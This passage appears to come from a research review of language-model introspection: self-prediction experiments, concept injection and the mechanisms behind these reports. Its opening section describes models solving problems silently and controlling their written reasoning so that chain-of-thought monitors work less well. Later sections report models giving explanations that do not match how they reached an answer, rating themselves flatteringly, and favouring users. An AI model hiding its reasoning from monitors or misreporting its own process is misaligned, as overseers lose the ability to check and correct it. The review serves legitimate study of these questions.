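The ability to solve problems silently improved as models got better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Developers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. If a model has *N* tokens to predict and gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is

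exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training, so developers can't easily avoid the side effect. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this link and urges all leading laboratories to publish the relevant figures.

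Some changes to a network's architecture also increased how much it could work out without writing. The forum post cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. In such a network, intermediate results can return to an earlier layer without becoming text. It would therefore need to write down results only for much longer calculations than a standard network would.

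Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A model with such control might leave a subject out of its written reasoning when told to, but still take it into account. OpenAI regards both properties as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

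Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about six minutes.

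A student who spends 40 minutes on a problem usually fills a page with working, which a teacher can compare with the student's explanation. When Astra solves the problem without writing out its reasoning, there is no page to compare. If a user then asks how it found the answer, Astra can give a textbook solution whether or not it used one, as Haiku could after adding 36 and 59. To check that explanation, researchers have to look for the intermediate steps in the model's activations.

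## Models that predict their own answers

Researchers can easily check a model's prediction of its own answer by asking the question and comparing, whereas its account of how it silently solved a problem is hard to check. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions and suggested that models make them by simulating themselves.

### The second letter of an unwritten word

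The researchers ask the model a hypothetical question about a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first. In a separate conversation, the researchers give it the prompt alone. If it writes "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

The researchers ask the model about a property of its hypothetical response, such as its second character, whether it is an even number, or whether it favours wealth in a business decision. Asking for the whole response would be too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the sentence.

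Binder and colleagues propose that the model answers in two steps within one forward pass. Some layers compute "Fuji", as they would if the input were only the unfinished sentence, and later layers identify its second letter.

This is hard partly because the prompt ends with words about characters and responses, so the model must retrieve the mountain from earlier in the text. It must compute "Fuji" early enough to leave layers for the second step. It must also retrieve the spelling, because it processes tokens rather than letters, and then output "u" instead of "Fuji", which the first step has made likely. The procedure can fit in one pass because the model simulates only the completion, not the act of predicting it.

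A model could also get "u" by learning that second letters are often vowels, or by guessing what a typical chatbot would write, though a guess of "Everest" would give "v". Binder and colleagues therefore compared each model with a rule that always gives the most common answer, and with a second model trained on the first model's behavior.

### What training added

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own answers about as well as the rule did. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. For instance, a model trained on the second letters of Wikipedia completions had to predict the second letters of animal names. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

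The examples might simply have taught GPT-4o facts about its own habits. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same kind of examples about GPT-4o.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own answers about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Training GPT-4o on more examples would probably not have closed the gap, because its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point when predicting itself.

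The trained models also had some information about answers they might have given but didn't. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70 per cent. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, without these percentages. Even so, on lists of animals, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Binder and colleagues take this as a sign that a model may simulate a whole range of possible answers.

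In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a prediction. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. The predictions partly followed the behaviour, which is evidence of grounding. But fine-tuning can alter many parts of a network at once, so the result does not show that the model made its predictions by simulating an answer. A more direct test would replace "Fuji" with "Everest" in the activations and check whether the predicted second letter changes from "u" to "v". Binder and colleagues left the mechanism to future work on models with public weights.

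When the answer was long, the models did no better than the simple rule at predicting the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model writes a review over hundreds of forward passes and has only one in which to predict its sentiment. But long answers are harder to predict by any method, so the failures are only weak evidence of self-simulation. Newer models can do much more work without writing it out, so they may be able to predict longer answers.

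The skill also did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of itself. When asked whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it, the trained Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

### The comparison with a near twin

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and were trained on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict its own answers better than another model does simply because the other model is less similar to it. They argue that the comparison should be with a nearly identical model.

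They tested 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in the random weights from which training began. For pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and the other not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should have tracked those probabilities more closely than they tracked a very similar model's.

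The correlation between models' replies and their probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Across pairs of models, the correlation depended on how similar the two were, and models had no extra advantage in predicting their own probabilities. The result was the same when the models chose the next word of a text, including texts made of random words, where there was no right answer for them to agree on.

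These models had no training in self-prediction, and the questions were about English, not the model. A model could answer them from grammar rules it had read, without drawing on the probabilities it uses to write. The experiment therefore does not refute Binder and colleagues, but it identifies a control they lacked.

If a similar model can predict a model's answers, that is a stronger objection to privileged access than to self-simulation. When a model predicts its answer by working it out, a near twin that works out its own answer will usually be right about the first model too. The informative prompts are those on which the twins differ. Suppose each is asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete a sentence, and the model would write "Fuji" while its twin would write "Everest". If the model simulates itself, it should predict "u" for its own answer.

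The fine-tuning experiment comes close to this test because GPT-4o was nearly the same model before and after training on the 1,000 examples. On the prompts where the two versions answered differently, the later version's predictions matched its own answers better than they matched the earlier version's. Similarity between different companies' models cannot explain that result, although a general shift towards certain kinds of answer might have affected both the answers and the predictions.

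### Later attempts to find an advantage

Researchers have since repeated the comparison between models in several forms, with mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how they would respond if a prompt were different. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one. But the other models came from different families, so the likeness objection applies here too.

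Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested how well models predict themselves without being trained to do so. In one task, models had to predict a particular word of a reply, anywhere from the first to the tenth. Across all the tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for an explanation by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asking it what the first or second word of its response would be. The model had not been trained to make such predictions, but it became better at giving the assigned words. A question about the first word may trigger the ordinary response, which begins with that word. Binder and colleagues excluded this easy case by asking about a property of the response.

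In another of their tasks, a model had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning in writing. GPT-5.2's immediate predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. When the researchers examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may improve the model's immediate judgement without making it simulate the longer reasoning.

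Predictions about more complicated behaviour look much less like self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would behave in ways such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a company's rules. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the models' own behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35.

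The models behaved differently from one another, especially on tests of rule-breaking, so knowing these differences could have helped a model predict its own behaviour. But they seem to have relied on a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly made its answers more flattering, lowering its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

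To simulate giving in to a user, a model would have to work out its first answer, the user's objection and its second answer before writing a word. The models that Binder and colleagues tested succeeded when predicting a single word or choice. The two sets of results are compatible if models can simulate one short step but rely on general knowledge for anything longer.

Models also have little advantage over other models in predicting whether their own answers will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which questions Llama3-70B would answer correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations to predict their mistakes. On full sets of mathematics questions, a classifier that used another model's activations did just as well as one that used the model's own. The same questions tend to be hard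 for different models, so a model's private knowledge can add little to the prediction.

### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan also tested whether a model could report its sampling temperature, which it could not do by imitating people. If the last layer gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the program picks it with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that one token scores two points more than another. At a temperature of 0.5, the program is about 55 times as likely to pick the first. At 1.5, it is only about four times as likely.

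Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged its temperature low. At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged its temperature high. Both judgements were correct, but Comșa and Shanahan note that others were not, and they did not measure accuracy.

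Any reader could make the same inference. Zakharova compares it to reading a paragraph by any writer and judging from its style whether that writer was anxious or confident.

The style a prompt requests can also easily make this inference wrong. In their paper on privileged access, Song and colleagues asked four newer models for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Overall, they were no more accurate than chance.

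A model could in principle estimate its temperature better than a reader could. The temperature acts only after the last layer, so the activations that produce a token don't contain it. But the model has assigned probabilities to all the tokens it might write, while a reader sees only the ones the program picked. If the program keeps picking tokens to which the model gave low probabilities, the temperature is probably high. This clue would work even if the model had been asked for a crazy sentence, because it would then give odd words higher probabilities. The models that Song and colleagues tested evidently did not use this clue well.

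### Habits acquired in training

Some models can describe their own habits without being told about them. In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without stating that the models behaved this way. The models could then describe themselves as preferring risk or their code as insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a network can produce such descriptions. They left the original weights *W* of one layer alone and trained only an addition to them, called an adapter. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes

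*Wx* + *α*(*a*·*x*)*b*

Here *α* is a fixed number, *a* and *b* are lists of numbers learned in training, and *a*·*x* is a single number that depends on the input. The adapter can therefore push the layer's output only along the direction *b*. With this adapter, the model trained on gambles showed awareness of its taste for risk in all its answers, and 85 per cent of the answers about insecure code showed awareness too. Pushing the output by the same amount in a single direction for every input worked about as well.

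Such a push could make the model both choose the risky gamble and say "risk" when someone asks its preference. The description would be grounded in the sense that removing the push would change it. But as in Lindsey's example of a model stimulated to say "love", the network would not have to represent the preference as the model's own. The model also would not have to imagine a gamble and observe what it would choose.

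Another explanation for reports like those about insecure code, suggested by Song and colleagues, is that the models' original training text already linked such code with admissions of writing it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then trained them out of it. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second. Either explanation could account for the ratings changing with the behaviour.

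Atkinson and colleagues excluded the second explanation by making the habits arbitrary. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. When Gregor Samsa chose between washing machines, for example, each machine *x* had a value

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where each *x*ᵢ is one of five features, such as noise or price, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *p*ᵢ is a random number that determines how much Samsa likes or dislikes the feature. The model saw only pairs of machines and the right choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

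The model made good choices long before it could accurately report the weights behind them. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although none of the training examples included a request for a report.

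To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a small adapter for a new character on the early version and another on the late version. They made 32 such pairs, in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported well. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported well and 0.08 in those that reported poorly, where 1 is an exact match.

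How well a model reports a preference seems to depend on where in its layers the preference is located. In the models that reported well, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the models that reported poorly, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. The preference may have entered the computation too late for the layers that produce reports to use it. In support of this, a smaller model with 40 layers gave better reports when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained them all.

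The researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the poor ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is direct evidence of a shared cause, at least for simple preferences in adapters. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, however, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues note that a model could be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but do not come from the process they describe.

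Sharing a cause with the model's choices does not make these reports simulations. To find Samsa's weights by simulation, the model would have to compare many washing machines before it replied. It more likely reads the stored preference that also guides its choices, which is a way of using a self-model.

### Asking a copy

People find it hard to work out what they would have thought if they had not known something. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same difficulty in GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also gave each model a version that left out race and gender, which showed what it actually decided without knowing them.

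The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from these blind decisions. The measure is the difference in log(*P*(yes)/*P*(no)), so zero would be a perfect match.

| What the researchers asked the model to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate its decision if it had not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
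| Consider only a redacted version shown later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models came closest to their blind decisions when they did not try to imagine lacking the information. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the blind decisions. A model that could accurately simulate how it would answer without the information would have scored near zero in the third row.

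Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the researchers asked what each model would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 per cent of the time and Qwen 8 per cent. The models usually left race and gender out of the prompt, but they sometimes revealed the gender with "he" or "she", or omitted the question.

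To see what the models would do with a good reply, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copy's answers. Both models mostly adopted those answers. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than under any of the instructions alone, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The method worked less well for disputes where one side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. The models did have access to the copy's verdict, but a continuing bias towards the user could produce the same figures without any intention to flatter.

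Christian and Mazor call this "literal self-simulation". In one respect it is the most complete self-simulation in these experiments, since the copy has the same weights and runs the same layers, and no step is missing. The original model receives the copy's result before it answers. Like the six-line program, it therefore simulates itself in the full sense, as long as the tool counts as part of the system and the redacted prompt is right.

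A model that predicts its own answer by prompting a copy of itself does not meet the criteria for introspection. The result returns as text, so the method fails the test of internality. Anyone with access to GPT-4.1 could send the same prompt and receive the same kind of answer, so the model has no privileged access either. The copy also shows what the model would decide in a different situation, not what it is thinking in this one.

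Even so, the model could use a copy of itself to learn something about the causes of its decisions. GPT-4.1 can compare its decision about an applicant with that of a copy that is not told the applicant's race or gender. If the decisions differ by more than random sampling would explain, the missing information caused the difference. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment could not run this test, because they could not choose again without having seen where the stockings lay. Testing a copy does not require the model or its builders to understand the weights, but it does not show the steps by which the information affected the decision.

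## Models asked to notice a concept placed in their activations

If Claude tells a user that it is thinking about the sea, the user can't check this against a later answer, as they could a prediction, and further questions only produce more statements of the same kind. Lindsey points out that training on human writing also teaches models to act like introspective agents whether or not they are. A model can produce the same sentence whether its report is grounded or confabulated.

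Lindsey's solution was to put a known concept into the model's internal state. In this method, called concept injection, a researcher adds the concept's activation pattern to the network while the model processes a conversation, then asks the model what it notices. The researcher knows the right answer without having put it in the text.

### Planting a thought

To obtain the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply began. Subtracting the average activations for many other words left a list of numbers, called a vector, for what is distinctive about bread:

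*v* = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

During the test, the program adds this vector to the activations *h* at the same layer, multiplied by a number *α* that sets the strength of the injection:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model replies.

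No theory predicts the best layer or strength, so Lindsey tried many. Weak injections usually had no visible effect. With strong ones, the concept dominated the reply, as when a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Claude Opus 4.1 did best at a moderate strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Another Claude model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and only then name the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" can read the word back and remark that it is odd, as happened in some replies when the concept was injected in late layers.

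With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at best. In 100 control trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is too low to account for the successes.

Most trials still failed. In one reply after an injection of "ocean", the model denied that there was any injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 noticed abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" more often than other words. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful replies often included details that nobody can check, such as Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly after an injection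 of "constellations". Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified.

Lindsey tested whether a model simply treats an injected concept as a word it has read. While a model was reading a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. Every model tested could do both far more often than chance, so the injection had not overwritten the text.

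### The word that Claude disowned

Developers can write part of a model's reply themselves and let the model continue from there. Lindsey showed Claude an ordinary sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in "bread" as Claude's answer. When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, Claude usually replied that the word was an accident.

Lindsey repeated the conversation with the same text, but injected the vector for bread while Claude was processing the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 then denied having meant the word less often, and sometimes explained why bread had come to mind. This did not happen when Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, or when the bread vector was injected later, during the question about whether Claude had meant the word.

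Unlike many people in choice blindness experiments, Claude usually rejected a word it had not chosen until Lindsey also altered the traces of what it had been about to say. After accepting the word, Claude made up a reason for saying it, much as people did when given the wrong photograph.

Claude could tell its own words from planted ones by consulting a stored record of the answer it had been preparing, or by working out afresh what it would have said and comparing that with "bread". The second method would be a form of self-simulation. Lindsey favours the first, because the injection changed Claude's verdict even though the text was the same. But the injection altered the activations for the sentence itself, so a model that worked out its answer afresh from those activations might also arrive at "bread". Lindsey accepts that the two methods lie on a spectrum.

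The effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the network, and absent at the layer where Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the different results probably come from several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty.

### A signal that the answer hides

The weights of Claude models are private, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a stricter procedure. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and asked about it afterwards, so the model had to rely on the activations it had stored for the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", rather than collecting replies.

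With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's later computation can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

The signal was stronger inside the network than in its answers. Researchers can convert the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did so, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having inner states, but did not test this.

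The model may not have learned from the document how to look inward. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was highest, at 84 per cent, when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the explanation with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that they had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Accuracy under a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of what a model can detect.

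Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the Qwen model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, in an order that they kept changing. They measured how much the choice *y* revealed about the injected concept *x* by the mutual information

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂(*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)))

which is 0 bits if the choices are unrelated to the concepts and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if they are always right. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits when the researchers read the choice from a layer near the end. The model picked out "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Random damage to the activations could not produce this pattern. Nor could a simple urge to write the injected word, because the answer was a number.

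### Models that guess "apple"

A network can carry information about an injected concept without detecting that the concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something happened and then guess what it was. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts.

At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of coherent replies at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 per cent for claiming detection and 12.9 per cent for naming the concept. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

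"Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "mountain" for "volcanoes". Instead, the wrong guesses were common, concrete and mostly pleasant words.

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that it no longer pushed Qwen towards the concept during the reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones appeared later, at about 43 words on average for the layer with the longest delay. These results suggest that Qwen first detected an anomaly, and that the continuing injection then sometimes steered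 it to the right word before it guessed "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who explained a real preference with invented reasons. Lederman and Mahowald's account also changes how we should read Lindsey's 20 per cent. A successful reply had to name the right concept. Steering alone can make a model produce a name, much as it produces "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment, so the part that needs explaining is the model's claim to have detected something.

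Detection may sometimes depend on the concept's content. The choices from the numbered list show that information about the concept can affect an answer after the injection has stopped. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that prompts that improved detection in their Qwen model tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68. But they found no significant correlation in two larger models, and accept that a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as injected.

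### A general push towards "yes"

Injecting the vector for bread into a model's activations should make the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected concept. Critics have suggested that an injection may disturb the network in a way that makes "yes" more likely whatever the question.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They measured its preference between the two answers as

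*s* = log(*P*(yes) / *P*(no))

Without an injection, *s* was −3.96 for the question about injected thoughts. A strong injection in the first layer raised *s* by an average of 3.19 for that question and by 3.22 for a factual question with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. Llama's apparent detection was entirely due to the general push.

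This result also reveals a weakness in some of the earlier controls. Lindsey had injected concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes". But the effect of a given increase in *s* on the probability of "yes" depends on where *s* starts. If *s* starts at −3.96, the probability is about 2 per cent, and adding 3.19 raises it to about 32 per cent. If the model is almost certain the answer is no, and the probability of "yes" starts at 0.01 per cent, the same increase raises it only to about 0.24 per cent. An injection can therefore have little visible effect on a question with an obvious answer, even if it increases *s* by enough to clearly change the answers to a question about injected thoughts.

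An injection might also make a model less certain in general, raising the probability of "yes" where it would otherwise answer a firm "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with questions that often confuse their model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on these questions, compared with up to 39.1 on the question about injection. Under several prompts, the shift was larger on the confusing questions than on the question about injection. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so any loss of certainty came from injecting concepts, not from disturbing the activations in general.

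Lederman and Mahowald made the comparison on a ratio scale, as Hahami and colleagues had, but got a different result. In their two large models, when the question was about injected thoughts, injection often multiplied the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers by 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model still answered "no". Injection lowered the ratio on plain factual questions, so a shift shared by all questions cannot explain the increase.

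Questions that resembled the injection prompt were a bigger problem. At one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where this did not happen. At those layers, Qwen still answered "yes" more often to the question about its own thoughts than to any of the controls, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw detection rates suggest.

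Hahami and colleagues removed "yes" from the possible answers, so a general push towards "yes" could not explain a correct answer. They showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. Llama was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The ability was limited to injections in the first few layers.

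### How a network stops answering "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give another argument against a simple push. Suppose a model reports an injected vector *v* whenever its component along one fixed direction *d* exceeds a threshold *t*:

*v*·*d* > *t*

The threshold must be positive, or at least not negative, because the model reports nothing when *v* is zero. Now take the vectors *A* and *B* for two concepts and inject their difference in both directions. Since

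(*A* − *B*)·*d* = −(*B* − *A*)·*d*

at most one of the two injections can pass the threshold. Macar and colleagues tried this in Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, it detected both injections. One direction towards "yes" may contribute, but it cannot be the whole mechanism.

Macar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the network's features, the more interpretable units that a second network learns to extract. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. In earlier layers, a great many weak "evidence carriers" respond to injections in different directions. Each makes the gates slightly less active, and when together they reduce the gates' activity enough, the model no longer answers "no" by default.

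To test this, the researchers restored the leading gate features to their normal activity during injections, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the reduced activity into runs without an injection, Gemma reported an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. This resembles a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default unless features for a familiar name suppress the refusal.

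Gemma acquired this mechanism after its initial training. Before fine-tuning, its answers reported a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger relative of the model Dalton studied, detection became reliable only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Other fine-tuning seems to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Fine-tuning models to detect injections can raise the detection rate further.

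*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looked for a mechanism in attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Only its first token counted as the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as a clue. With concepts that had worked well in a preliminary test, three open models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection, so false alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment.

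In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" mainly affected whether the model reported a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly determined which position it named. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads had their normal output, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads' output carried the location.

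These experiments show that the reports depend on an internal path that researchers can interrupt at particular places. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone that the reports are grounded in the model's internal state. But the model answers "no" by default, and many kinds of disturbance can switch that default off. This mechanism could also be an elaborate version of the rule that prints "my activations were altered" when a number gets too large.

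### Tampering inside and oddities in the text

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but nobody alters the activations.

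When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. Llama's results were better than Claude's. But both models frequently reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials.

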